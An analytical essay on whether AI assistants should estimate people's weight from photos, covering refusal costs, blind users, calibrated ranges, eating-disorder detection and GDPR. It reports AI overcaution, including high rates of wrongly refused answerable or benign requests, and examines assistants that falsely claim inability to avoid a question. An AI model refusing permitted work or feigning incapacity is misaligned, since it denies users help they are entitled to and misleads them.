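The simplest argument for refusing is that little evidence supports the estimate's accuracy. Even purpose-built estimators make large errors on unfamiliar photos, and nobody has published comparable error figures for assistants. A careful professional wouldn't normally quote a measurement from a method whose error is unknown.

The possible harm is also out of proportion to the benefit. A slightly high estimate can lower a chronic dieter's mood, and any estimate can reinforce the cycle of checking and reassurance. An estimate usually offers only a little more convenience or amusement than stepping on a scale.

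This argument works only if the user has a scale they can use, and not everyone does. Some people are travelling or can't stand on one, and some weigh more than their scale can measure. Others have got rid of theirs because a therapist asked them not to weigh themselves. If the assistant sends these patients to a scale, it has only replaced one way of checking with another. The sample deflection has this problem because it mentions the scale before the user has answered the question about purpose. It would be safer to ask first and suggest a scale only if the answer calls for it.

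Assistants can also refuse questions they should answer. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a version of the Llama 3.1 model made up the fewest answers but wrongly refused 57% of the questions it could have answered. An assistant that learned to avoid the subject of bodies might likewise refuse to calculate BMI from a height and weight the user typed in, or to help choose a jacket size from a chest measurement.

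### What a refusal can cost

A user may take a refusal as a negative judgment of their body. The closest evidence comes from people who use AI for mental health support. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 such users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of the 53. One user described feeling shame at replies such as "I can't talk about that". A professional warned that someone who already feels hopeless may conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". A person who fears looking too big could similarly conclude that the true answer was too bad to tell them.

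The survey results were less dramatic than the interviews. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users rated the refusals they were shown at 3.64 and professionals at 4.07, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4. Most of the examples came from online complaints, so typical refusals may be better than these ratings suggest.

Whether a refusal reveals a judgment about a user's appearance depends on whom the assistant refuses. Suppose it classifies 5% of users as looking ill, and refuses 80% of them but only 10% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 users, it refuses 40 whom it classified as looking ill and 95 whom it didn't. A user who is refused therefore has a 30% chance of having been classified as looking ill, compared with 5% before they asked. If the assistant refuses everyone, the chance stays at 5%, and users can't learn from a refusal how it classified them.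 The explanation "I don't estimate anyone's weight" is therefore reassuring if it is true.

Inconsistent refusals also encourage people to keep trying. If an assistant refuses four times out of five, a user who asks in five new chats has about a two-in-three chance of getting a number. Unpredictable rewards also help keep a habit going, so inconsistent refusals may be worse for a compulsive checker than a rule with no exceptions.

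Users can also switch to another app. One of Tang's interviewees moved to Gemini after ChatGPT repeatedly declined to discuss her religious practices, and found that it could at least "guide me somehow". This is a single anecdote about a different subject, and nobody knows how many people would change apps over a weight estimate. But less careful apps are easy to find, including chatbots made to score people's looks.

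The effect of a refusal on vulnerable users depends on how many leave and where they go. If the refusal itself does no harm, and half of these users move to an app that is 1.5 times as harmful as the assistant's estimate would have been, refusing reduces the total harm by a quarter. If 80% instead move to an app that is twice as harmful as the estimate, refusing increases the total by 60%. A deflection might persuade more of them to stay, because it gives them something to do next.

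The third objection is that refusing treats adults as fragile. Another of Tang's interviewees mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and the assistant told him to see a doctor. "I know I can see a doctor. I'm not stupid," he said, and he called the reply infantilising. An adult who wants a guess for fun could fairly make the same complaint.

An assistant that refuses because estimates from photos are inaccurate isn't suggesting that the user is fragile. But if the user replies, "I know it's rough, just guess," they have accepted the error, and accuracy is no longer a reason to refuse. The remaining reason is the risk to other people, whom the assistant can't reliably distinguish from this user. Refusing may still be justified, since many safety rules inconvenience careful people for the sake of others, but the assistant should give that reason instead of repeating the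 one about accuracy.

### Blind users and the mirror

Refusing to describe people's appearance disadvantages blind users the most. Be My Eyes began testing its AI tool for blind people in March 2023. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the app stopped describing faces to Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester in New Zealand, and gave privacy as the reason. Mosen felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person.

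Besides worrying about privacy, OpenAI didn't want the tool to judge people's gender or emotions, or to recognise them by their faces, which could break the law in places that require consent for facial recognition.

By September 2023 the Be My Eyes app was rejecting any picture with a face in it, according to Redmond, who writes for Vision Ireland, an organisation for people with sight loss. Redmond describes furious arguments in users' Facebook groups. On 18 September the company sided with the users in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), explaining that without basic descriptions of faces, blind people find it hard to "check their own appearance" or enjoy family photos.

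The descriptions came back the next morning, and the company's chief executive didn't explain to Redmond what had changed. A week later OpenAI announced its plan to let the app describe people without naming them. It left open whether blind people should get special treatment in its rules more generally and didn't say whether the app's descriptions could include a person's weight.

Other blind users have described what they want from such a tool. In Be My Eyes' *A Game Changer*, a user called Sana values being able to ask about something on her body that is "too personal to show somebody". The participants in *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025) were more hesitant, and most had not used generative AI to check their appearance. They relied on touch, friends and family, or services that could spot a stain. One remembered such a service alerting her that her bra was showing. She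 would consider using AI for this if it guaranteed complete privacy. Another wanted to know exactly where a wrinkle or spot was, and how certain the answer was.

The wording of a description matters too. A user in *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) suggested "a woman with grey hair" instead of "an older woman", because hair colour is a fact and "older" is a judgement. By the same principle, "the shirt is tight across your stomach" is better than "you look overweight". Redmond jokingly asked the app whether he was a fine specimen of a man, and it agreed that he was "well-presented". A blind person who uses the app as a mirror can't easily check such a compliment.

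*AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports a University of Maryland study which found that Be My AI, the Be My Eyes tool, often gave blind users long answers instead of the specific detail they needed.

None of these users is reported to have asked for their weight. A mirror doesn't show a person's weight in kilograms, and a blind person can measure it with a talking scale. These users therefore lose little if an assistant declines to estimate their weight, but a lot if it refuses to describe their body at all. An assistant can leave out the estimate and still describe how their clothes fit.

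### Declining openly

Some therapists also decline to talk about a person's looks. Emily Hemendinger, the Colorado therapist whom Hastings interviewed, tells patients and friends, "I'm not going to comment on your appearance," and then asks how they are feeling. She advises families to respond to the emotion too, for example by saying "that sounds like a really hard thought to have", instead of insisting that the person looks fine.

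Hemendinger accepts that the person may still go to ChatGPT for reassurance, but then it doesn't come from their relative. An assistant that gives this reassurance undoes some of the family's work.

An assistant could adapt Hemendinger's approach for someone who asks, "Do I look too big?" It might reply, "I'm not going to comment on your size, but it sounds as though this is bothering you. What brought it on?" This would be a strange reply to someone filling in a form who asks, "How much do I weigh?", because it assumes distress that the user hasn't expressed. The approach is also one therapist's practice, and she cites no trial of it in the interview. Her patients come back to the same person, whereas an assistant's user can start a new chat and ask again.

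Her statement is honest because she could comment and openly chooses not to. "I'm unable to estimate weight from photos" is deceptive if the assistant would produce a number when asked in another way, because the assistant is deliberately giving the user the false belief that it has no estimate to offer. "I can't tell your weight from a photo" is more defensible, since nobody can do so accurately, but it can mislead in the same way. The assistant can avoid the problem by saying "I could guess, but I'd rather not, because I could easily be 10 kg out."

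Pretending to be unable to answer is tempting because it feels kind. The interviewee who had felt shamed by refusals preferred a message from Replika, a companion chatbot: "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." That wording blames the system instead of the user. The message is fine if it is true, but it is a lie if the assistant only uses it to avoid the question.

A user who is told that the assistant can't estimate weight from a photo can find out that this is false. They might upload a friend's photo, or call the question a game, and get a number straight away. They would then have good reason to think the assistant had made an exception for their body, which is the conclusion a gentle excuse is supposed to prevent. The lie also makes the assistant's other statements about its limits less believable, including a warning that it can't work out a safe dose of medicine.

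A deflection can deceive without stating anything false if it changes the subject so smoothly that the user doesn't notice. The same interviewee called such replies "camouflage" and came to prefer blunt refusals, because she could at least recognise them. In the first sentence of the sample deflection, the assistant declines to give an estimate, which avoids this problem.

Tang's interviews also give some support for asking about the user's purpose. Users wanted the assistant to check what they meant before it refused, and a professional said that a clinician faced with a worrying request would ask, "what are you seeking from this?" The question is useful only if the assistant uses the answer to decide what to do next, instead of suggesting a scale whatever the user replies.

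### A chatbot for body image

If a user wants an estimate because they feel bad about their body, a scale or tape measure won't help much. An assistant could suggest JEM, a chatbot that provides information about body image and eating disorders and short exercises based on psychotherapy. JEM follows fixed rules instead of generating its own replies, so a user presumably can't talk it into estimating their weight.

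Sharp (2026) reports on six months of JEM's use in Australia and Canada. The 230 people who completed the main survey were aged 13 to 64, and many were young women or non-binary people. Average satisfaction was 76 in Australia and 79 in Canada. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, it scored 86.5 and 89.5, which counts as excellent.

Some users, between 75 and 276 for each exercise, also rated their mood and body satisfaction immediately before and after the exercise. The ratings were generally better afterwards, by amounts that ranged from very small to large.

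These results are encouraging but don't show that JEM caused the improvement. The respondents chose to take part, and people who disliked an exercise may have left before the second rating. There was no control group, and people who turn to a chatbot when they feel low often feel somewhat better soon afterward anyway. The ratings also cover single sessions, so they don't show whether users later checked their bodies less.

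An assistant would have to be careful about when it mentioned JEM. A person who wanted an estimate for a form might find the suggestion insulting, and an abrupt referral can feel like a dismissal. One professional in Tang's study compared giving someone only a crisis number to "hanging up on them" and recommended offering a choice of services instead. JEM has so far been available only in Australia and Canada, so the assistant would also need to know where the user lives.

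## Can a range be both honest and harmless?

A hedged range is a compromise between guessing and declining. It gives the user something to go on and lets the assistant acknowledge that it doesn't know exactly. But an assistant can easily give a range that is too narrow, and people often read ranges in ways the writer didn't intend.

### What makes a range honest

Nobody can judge honesty from one range. If an assistant says "55 to 65 kg" and the person weighs 68 kg, the miss may be due to chance. But if it gives a thousand people a range it calls 95%, about 950 of those ranges should contain the person's true weight. The share of ranges that contain the true value is called their coverage, and an assistant is calibrated if this share is close to the percentage it states.

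High coverage is easy to achieve with very wide ranges. "Between 30 and 250 kg" is right for nearly every adult but useless. Researchers therefore often use an interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width of the range. Lower scores are better. For an 80% range, each kilogram of width adds one point, and each kilogram by which the range misses adds ten. If a person weighs 80 kg, "65 to 75 kg" scores 10 + 10 × 5 = 60, while "55 to 85 kg" scores 30. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) explains that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting its real uncertainty rather than a range that is too narrow or too wide.

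### From an average error to a range

A published average error is enough to work out a rough range. If the errors are centred on zero and follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is 1.25 times their average size. Digital Scale's average error of 7.9%, on photos from a weight-loss programme, then gives:

standard deviation = 1.25 × 7.9% ≈ 9.9%

95% range = ±1.96 × 9.9% ≈ ±19%

For a person estimated at 60 kg, that range is about 48 to 72 kg. If they are 1.65 m tall, their BMI could be anywhere from 17.8 (underweight) to 26.3 (overweight). The table also shows narrower ranges, and the ranges based on Digital Scale's 13.4% error on unfamiliar photos.

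| Intended coverage | Average error of 7.9% | Average error of 13.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56 to 64 kg | 53 to 67 kg |
| 80% | 52 to 68 kg | 47 to 73 kg |
| 95% | 48 to 72 kg | 40 to 80 kg |

An assistant looking at a casual photo may be less accurate than either column suggests. The calculation also assumes that someone has supplied the person's height and that percentage errors are equally large for everyone. It treats the error as a percentage of the estimate, although the researchers measured it as a percentage of the true value. Correcting for this only changes the range from 48 to 72 kg to 50 to 74 kg.

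The assumption that errors are centred on zero matters much more, because shrinkage makes it false for the thinnest and heaviest people. In the earlier example, a person with a BMI of 16 got an average estimate of 19.6. A range of ±19% around 19.6 starts at 15.8, so it barely includes 16. Any estimate above about 19.9 gives a range that excludes the person's true BMI, which would happen nearly half the time.

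With a 7.9% average error, an estimate of "58 to 62 kg" would contain the true weight only about one time in four, even though it sounds cautious. For someone 1.65 m tall, the 80% range corresponds to a BMI of 19.2 to 24.8, which is entirely healthy, while the 95% range from the same photo extends into both underweight and overweight. A user can't interpret either range without knowing how often it should contain the true weight.

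An honest range may tell the user very little. Guessing 67 kg for every woman in Farina's study, without looking at anyone, would be off by roughly 10 kg on average, which corresponds to a 95% range of 42 to 92 kg. With Digital Scale's error on unfamiliar photos, a woman estimated at 67 kg would get a range of 45 to 89 kg. Although the groups of people differ, the photo seems to narrow the range only slightly.

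### Setting the width from real errors

Engineers can avoid assuming a bell curve by using conformal prediction, which sets the width of a range from errors the estimator has actually made. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a common version. Applied to weight, it would work like this:

1. Engineers train an estimator on photos of people with known weights.
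2. They run it on photos of 99 other people with known weights and record the size of each error.
3. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and, for a 95% range, take the 95th.
4. They add that error to each new estimate, and subtract it, to get the range.

If the 95th error is 15 kg, a user whose estimate is 60 kg gets a range of 45 to 75 kg. When a new user's error is sorted with the other 99, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th error. This is true however poor the estimator is, as long as the new user and photo come from the same pool as the other 99.

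A casual selfie may well come from a different pool than the photos used to set the range. The closest test used photos of food. Lian (2026), in *Single-Image Food Mass Estimators Do Not Transfer Their Gram Scale Across Datasets*, trained a network on 2,253 photos of weighed cafeteria dishes. Its errors on held-out dishes were then used, much as in conformal prediction, to set ranges meant to contain the true weight 90% of the time. A dish estimated at 100 g got a range of 74 to 135 g. On other photos from the same cafeteria, 89.8% of the ranges contained the true weight. On three other collections, the figures were 49.3%, 32.1% and 0.9%. The 0.9% was for meal trays photographed from further away, where the estimates were typically about seven times too small.

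Lian then added studio photos of food to the training and calibration data. Coverage rose to about 90% on two of the three collections, but the typical range for the studio photos nearly tripled in width. Coverage on the meal trays was still only 7%. A separate check on how closely each photo resembled the training photos flagged most of the unfamiliar ones. An assistant could use a similar check to withhold a range, though the check couldn't show how wrong the estimate was.

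Conformal prediction can also work on average but fail for a particular group. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but for none under 25. The same could happen to very thin users. If they make up 1% of users and their ranges are always wrong, the ranges will still be right for 95% of users overall if they are right for 96% of everyone else.

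Without assumptions about the data, only infinitely wide ranges can guarantee 95% coverage for every individual. Barber and colleagues show that even guaranteeing it for every possible group containing at least a tenth of users requires ranges almost as wide as giving everyone a 99.5% range. With Digital Scale's smaller error, and assuming errors follow a bell curve, the 99.5% range for a person estimated at 60 kg would be 43 to 77 kg.

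Ranges can fail for the people who most need a reliable answer. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, checked conformal ranges for biological and cognitive markers of Alzheimer's disease. Coverage was right on average but too low for high-risk groups in 57 of 68 combinations of group, forecasting model and target. Some groups were too small to calibrate separately. For others, the forecasts had more extreme errors, so a range that suited most patients was too narrow, and collecting more data would not fix this. Zhong and colleagues restored coverage for nearly every group, but some groups' ranges became more than twice as wide.

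Calibrating separately for very thin people is circular, because the assistant would have to know that a user is very thin before choosing the range, which is what the photo was supposed to show. It can't rely on its own estimate, because most people whose BMI it puts at 19.6 really are slim and healthy.

### Do today's models give honest ranges?

An assistant doesn't normally use conformal prediction. It writes "55 to 65 kg" in the same way as any other text, so the range is only as good as the model's sense of its own uncertainty. Several studies have tested this with questions in text:

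- Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked small models for rough orders of magnitude, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania.
- Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for population statistics on subjects such as health and salaries.
- Qin and Andriushchenko asked eleven models to forecast 1,000 figures in the news, with a search tool to help.
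- Siddiqui and Perera (2026), in *RehearsalBench*, asked newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, to predict how changes would affect simulated bank call centres.

| Study | Intended coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | 99% | About 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 79% at best |
| Siddiqui and Perera, leading models | 80% | 80% to 100% |
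| Siddiqui and Perera, two weaker models | 80% | Often 11% to 50% |

In the first three studies the models were badly overconfident. In Epstein's test, GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when the researchers asked for 90% coverage and only 64% when they asked for 99%. Hobor and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer made the ranges wider but didn't reliably bring their coverage closer to what was requested. Conformal prediction largely corrected the problem in both studies, so a company with suitable photos and measured weights could try it.

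The November 2026 results from Siddiqui and Perera are much better and show that overconfidence isn't inevitable. The leading models' ranges were, if anything, too wide. But the models had 26 weeks of management reports for each simulated bank, which is a far better basis for a range than one photo. The weaker models were still overconfident, and a user of a cheap or free assistant may well get one of those.

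The evidence on images is less encouraging, though some of it comes from older models. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on progressively noisier, blurrier or more compressed pictures. The models made more mistakes as the pictures got worse, but their stated confidence didn't fall enough to match. In Lian's study of food, the confidence reported by Qwen3-VL-32B, a more recent vision-language model, didn't track its errors either. None of these studies tested estimates of a person's weight.

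### How people read a range

Even a calibrated range can mislead, because many readers take one end of it as the answer. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an early experiment by Johnson and Slovic in which participants read about a chemical in drinking water. They were told that the most likely risk of cancer from it was one in a million, but that the risk could be as low as zero or as high as ten in a million. About half thought the highest number was correct.

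*Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Union's food safety agency (EFSA), suggests that such readers often understand the range but choose to be cautious. But *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* cites research in which members of the public largely ignored or misread confidence intervals.

*At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found in experiments that people also differ substantially in which values within a range they think are likely. Related research found that most people think either that all the values are equally likely or that the middle is most likely, but some think the ends are. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* found that highly numerate people made more accurate judgements overall but were more prone to treat all the values as about equally likely.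 If errors follow a bell curve, though, a weight near 60 kg is about seven times as likely as one near either end of a 95% range of 48 to 72 kg.

Adding a best estimate to a range helps more people see that the middle is most likely, and EFSA recommends giving one. For weight, though, this clearest form of a range would be "about 60 kg, probably between 48 and 72". That includes the direct estimate the range was meant to replace, and it gives a vulnerable user three numbers to worry about instead of one.

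How people read a range also depends on what they want to believe. In *Seeing What You Want to See*, Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) found that people's motivations and worldviews affected which values in an ambiguous range they thought likely. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for numeracy and reasoning ability, but weakened when they made the correct interpretation clear.

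These experiments weren't about readers' own bodies, but their results might still apply here. A person who is afraid of gaining weight could read "48 to 72 kg" as 72. Someone who is restricting food might adopt 48 as a goal, and a man who believes he is too small might take 48 as proof that he is. In McFarlane's experiment, a false scale reading only 2.3 kg too high upset chronic dieters, and the top of this range is 12 kg above the middle. Explaining that the ends of the range reflect the limits of the method might help some users, but a person who asks compulsively may still remember only the number they feared.

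A caveat in words avoids the extra numbers but leaves the reader to guess how large the error is. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* describes an experiment with an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some participants saw a range, and others read that the true figure could be "slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower. The corresponding ranges were about ±2%, ±5% and ±10%. By that standard, even "a lot" understates the uncertainty of a weight estimate with a range of ±19%.

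There seems to be no research on whether people remember the caveat that came with a weight estimate. A user who later forgets the caveat is left with what amounts to a direct estimate.

### Other ways to answer

Asking for the user's height narrows the range, but most of the uncertainty comes from judging the person's build. For a 1.65 m person estimated at 60 kg, Digital Scale's error gives a 95% range of 48 to 72 kg. When the film-actor networks estimated height from a picture, they were off by 5.56 cm on average. Adding an error of that size widens the range to about 45 to 75 kg.

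The assistant could also ignore the photo and give the healthy range for the user's height, which is about 50 to 68 kg at 1.65 m. This takes only simple arithmetic, and the assistant makes no claim about the user's body. But it doesn't answer the user's question, and a person with anorexia may treat a "normal" range as a rule.

**Comparing two photos** can be more accurate than estimating from one, as Manichand and colleagues suggest for tracking changes in BMI. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) draws a similar distinction between ranking and scoring for models that grade image tasks. In Lian's study, the network put different portions of the same food in roughly the right order even when its weight estimates were badly wrong, but counting the pixels that showed food worked just as well.

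An assistant can correct some of its error if it has an earlier photo of the user at a known weight. Suppose it estimates 54 kg from a photo taken when the user weighed 60 kg, which is 10% too low. If it estimates 58.5 kg from a new photo, dividing by 0.9 gives 65 kg. A similar correction, using one labelled photo of each food, reduced the average error in Lian's study from 42.6 to 28.3 g. But those photos had the same plate, camera angle and lighting. Two photos of a person usually differ more, and a user who knows their earlier weight can probably use a scale instead. Comparing photos is also a form of body checking, so this method may be the worst option for someone who already checks their body every day.

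**A clothing size** is less medical than a weight, and a wrong one usually leads to nothing worse than a return. It isn't necessarily more accurate. The measuring tool in Lin's experiment reduced average errors to about 6 cm for the chest and hips and 13 cm for the waist, while neighbouring sizes are often only 4 or 5 cm apart. Brands also size their clothes differently. The assistant would do better to ask what size the user wears in a familiar brand. A size can also upset someone who is afraid of being large, since "size 16" is still a number about their body.

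A description without numbers can be honest if it is limited to what the photo shows. "The jacket pulls across your shoulders when it's buttoned" gives the user something to act on, and they can check it by moving their arms. But "You look slim" is an estimate of body size in words, and it doesn't indicate how uncertain the estimate is.

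## Should the answer depend on who asks and whose body is shown?

Under a conditional policy, an assistant estimates weight by default but withholds numbers if it notices signs that they could do harm. Anthropic's rule against giving diet and exercise numbers to users who show signs of disordered eating works this way. Such a policy can give an answer to someone filling in a form without giving someone with anorexia a new number to fear. But the assistant has to tell these two people apart, and both may send a full-length photo with the same short message.

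### Signs of risk

An assistant could look for five signs, all of them unreliable:

- A stated history: "I'm recovering from anorexia" is the clearest sign. But Linardon (2026), in *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, points out that most people with eating disorders remain undetected, so many have no diagnosis to mention. Others will leave it out once they learn that it costs them the number.
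- Repeated requests: Chris Trondsen, a Californian therapist interviewed for The New York Times' *Body dysmorphic disorder may look like vanity*, says his patients spend hours asking chatbots for affirmation and for what they should fix. A new chat can hide this pattern unless the assistant remembers old ones. By the time a pattern appears, the user already has several numbers.
- Talk of restriction: one typical forum post in Wang's experiment begins "So close to my UGW", which is slang for "ultimate goal weight". Many users put it less tellingly, as discipline or fitness, and plenty of healthy people diet.
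- Apparent age: a face may look 15, but people often misjudge age, and the photo may show someone else. If the assistant treats every doubtful case as a minor, it will restrict some adults.
- An underweight appearance: severe starvation can be visible, but people of any size can have an eating disorder, and some people are thin because of their build or another illness.

The person's appearance may be the only one of these signs in a first message, and it is unreliable because shrinkage moves many very thin people's estimates above the underweight range. In the earlier example, a BMI of 16 led to an average estimate of 19.6. If such estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.75 points, which is consistent with an average error like Digital Scale's, only about one in three would fall in the underweight range.

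An assistant that responds differently when a user looks thin also has to judge the user's body, even if it never mentions the result. Its judgment may rest on a stereotype of what illness looks like. Linardon describes a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for realistic pictures of people with anorexia, bulimia and binge-eating disorder. Every picture showed a young White woman until the researchers told it to avoid clichés.

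### Can models detect disordered eating?

Models recognise eating disorders very well when someone describes a case and asks what is wrong. In *Benchmarking Generative Artificial Intelligence Against Human Judgment in Eating Disorder Case Recognition* (2026), Linardon and Messer repeatedly gave ChatGPT-5.4 a written case of a person with a restrictive eating disorder. They varied the person's weight and compared the model's answers with clinicians' answers from earlier research. The table shows how often ChatGPT and the clinicians recognised a definite or possible eating disorder.

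| Weight of the person described | ChatGPT-5.4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 47% |
| Average | 100% | 21% |
| Higher | 90% | 16% |

The clinicians' results got much worse as the person's weight rose, and ChatGPT's hardly did. This seems to conflict with Wang's finding that models reply less carefully to heavier users, but the studies used different tasks and models. Linardon and Messer asked ChatGPT to identify the problem, whereas Wang's users asked for advice and left the models to detect it. Asking an assistant to estimate weight from a photo is more like the requests in Wang's experiment.

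Anorexia is harder to diagnose from vague descriptions. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, gave 1,152 short case descriptions to ten model configurations. When the text included clear signs of anorexia, such as a loss of over 15% of body weight, the models diagnosed it almost every time. When the patient had only lost "a noticeable amount of weight", they diagnosed it 23.6% of the time on average. The researchers wrote the vague cases to fit other diagnoses too, so the lower figure isn't a failure rate. But the ordinary messages people send to an assistant are usually even vaguer.

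The models' diagnoses also changed with the patient's identity. When the symptoms were the same, the odds of an anorexia diagnosis were more than twice as high for men as for women, and nearly three times as high for Asian patients as for White patients. In Wang's experiment, though, women and White users got the more careful replies. The direction of the bias varies with the task, so a developer can't remove it with one fixed correction.

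Longer conversations give a model more information, although it may not use it. The company mpathic had clinicians play patients in conversations with six leading models. It reported in *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026) that all the models did worse on eating disorders than on suicide risk and missed subtle cues. An mpathic co-founder told Axios that advice also tends to get worse as conversations go on (*AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, 2026). AI labs pay mpathic to improve their models, so it has an interest in finding faults, and the labs have since released newer models.

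Some models seem to react more to the name of an illness than to the behaviour a user asks about. The three small models that Pucci and colleagues tested fully refused 0% to 16% of restrictive requests, such as one for a day's meals under 1,000 calories, when the user gave no other hint of risk. They fully refused 46% to 94% of ordinary requests, such as whether the user could eat butter, when the context was risky, for example because the user mentioned anorexia. A conditional policy that works like this penalises people who disclose an illness and fails to identify those who don't mention theirs.

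All of these studies test models on people who are ill or might be. The published results don't show how often a model suspects an eating disorder in someone healthy, which developers also need to know. They also don't show how well detection works outside written cases and role play. The older research rarely involves conversational AI. *Artificial intelligence in eating disorder research* covers 66 studies published between 2016 and 2025, and only one used conversational AI.

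No study seems to have tested whether a model can identify from a photo that someone has an eating disorder. *Characterization of Anorexia Nervosa on Social Media* describes a classifier that found 84% of the posts promoting eating disorders in its test, but identifying such posts is a different task from identifying an illness in the person shown.

### What a detector would do among 1,000 people

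Suppose a detector catches 80% of vulnerable users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. These figures are invented and probably generous for a first message. The results depend heavily on how many of the people who ask are vulnerable:

| Out of 1,000 people who ask | If 50 are vulnerable | If 200 are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable and flagged | 40 | 160 |
| Vulnerable but missed | 10 | 40 |
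| Not vulnerable but flagged | About 48 | 40 |
| Not vulnerable and given an estimate | About 902 | 760 |

If v is the share of vulnerable people among those who ask, the share of flags that are correct is:

0.8v ÷ (0.8v + 0.05(1 − v))

The share of flagged people who are vulnerable is slightly under half if 50 people are vulnerable and 80% if 200 are. The detector is no better in the second case, but there are more vulnerable people for it to find, and it misses four times as many of them.

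On the same numbers, with 50 vulnerable people, withholding estimates from everyone would protect the 10 whom the detector misses but would deny an estimate to 902 others. That policy is better only if the average harm an estimate does to a missed person is more than 90 times the average loss to each of the others from going without one. With 200 vulnerable people, the threshold falls to 19 times.

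A weaker detector strengthens the case for withholding estimates from everyone. If the detector identifies only 20% of vulnerable people from their first message and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the ratios fall to about 24 and 5.

Eating disorders may be more common among people who ask an assistant to estimate their weight or shape than in the general population, because people who worry about their bodies have more reason to ask. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *New eating disorder figures 'extremely concerning' says RCPsych* (2026) cites an estimate by Beat, a British charity, that 1 in 20 people have an eating disorder. Beat has also heard from helpline callers who sent photos to ChatGPT and asked it to guess their weight, though these calls can't show how common this is.

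Cosmetic surgery patients are a rough comparison, since they also seek an assessment of their looks. By Veale's estimates, body dysmorphic disorder is about seven times as common among them as among adults in general. *Body Dysmorphic Disorder in Aesthetic and Reconstructive Plastic Surgery* (Kaleeny and Janis, 2024) combined 65 studies and found that 18.6% of plastic surgery patients had the disorder.

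The contrast nearly disappears, though, if the rate in the general population is 17%, as *Prevalence of Body Dysmorphic Disorder* (Pérez‐Buenfil and Morales‐Sánchez, 2025) reports. That figure is far above other estimates of around 2%. Screening questionnaires usually identify more people than diagnostic interviews do, which may explain part of the gap.

Surgery is also expensive and painful, while asking a chatbot takes seconds, so many more people will ask out of idle curiosity. Perhaps 50 to 200 of every 1,000 people who ask are vulnerable, but this is a guess. An AI company could estimate the share by asking a random sample of people who ask about their weight to complete a short, anonymous screening questionnaire.

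### Photos of other people

The person in the photo may not be the user, and the assistant has no good way to check. It could compare the face with earlier photos of the user, but storing face data for this purpose would create a bigger privacy problem than the one it was meant to solve.

The easiest case is when the patient has agreed, for example when a carer needs a weight for someone who can't stand on a scale. The assistant still has only the carer's word for the consent, and a hoist scale or a recent medical record is much more accurate than an estimate from a photo.

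A parent may have a good reason to ask about a child's weight or shape, but the child may take the estimate as criticism. Asking for a clearer picture is also risky. Body-fat tools work best with little clothing, so the request could prompt someone to upload a photo of a nearly undressed child. An assistant should never ask for such a photo. A parent who is worried about a child's growth can have a doctor or nurse measure the child.

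Someone who uploads two photos of a partner and asks whether she has gained weight may be worried about her health or trying to control what she eats, and the photos don't show which. Strangers and classmates have even less protection. A teenager could upload a picture of a girl at school and post the estimate in a group chat, where a number from an AI may seem more objective than an insult.

The argument that adults can decide for themselves what to hear about their bodies doesn't apply when the photo shows someone else, because that person hasn't made that choice. They bear the harm of the estimate and may never learn that it exists.

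Insurers and employers could estimate BMI from thousands of applicants' profile pictures at once. Digital Scale's estimates from the face alone were off by an average of 3.66 BMI points. If its errors follow a bell curve centred on the true value, it would wrongly classify about one in three people with a BMI of 28 as obese. Applicants who didn't know about the estimate couldn't dispute it.

The law restricts some of these uses. US health insurers in the individual and small-group markets can't charge people more because of their weight, but life insurers routinely use height and weight. The Americans with Disabilities Act limits employers' medical questions, though only a few places, such as Michigan, ban weight discrimination itself. The EU's AI Act lists recruitment and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk uses of AI.

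### Is an estimated weight health data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveals their health status. An ordinary photo of a person doesn't automatically count, but an estimated BMI or a comment that the person looks obese very probably does. A weight estimate alone, such as "about 70 kg", is less clear, although the regulation's preamble includes information about a person's "physiological or biomedical state" as health data, whatever its source.

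An estimate can be wrong and still count as health data. In 2015, the joint advisory body of Europe's data-protection authorities said that a conclusion about someone's health status is health data even if it is inaccurate. An estimate may also count when it is uncertain whose body is shown. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even when the medicines are only probably for the customer.

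Under the GDPR, a company needs a specific legal ground to process health data, and for a chatbot that will usually be explicit consent. Users can consent for themselves but not for a colleague in their photo. The law exempts people acting for purely personal purposes, so it often won't apply to the user, but it still applies to the company.

The GDPR also protects biometric data, but photos count as biometric data only if software processes them in a way that can identify the person. Estimating weight doesn't require such processing.

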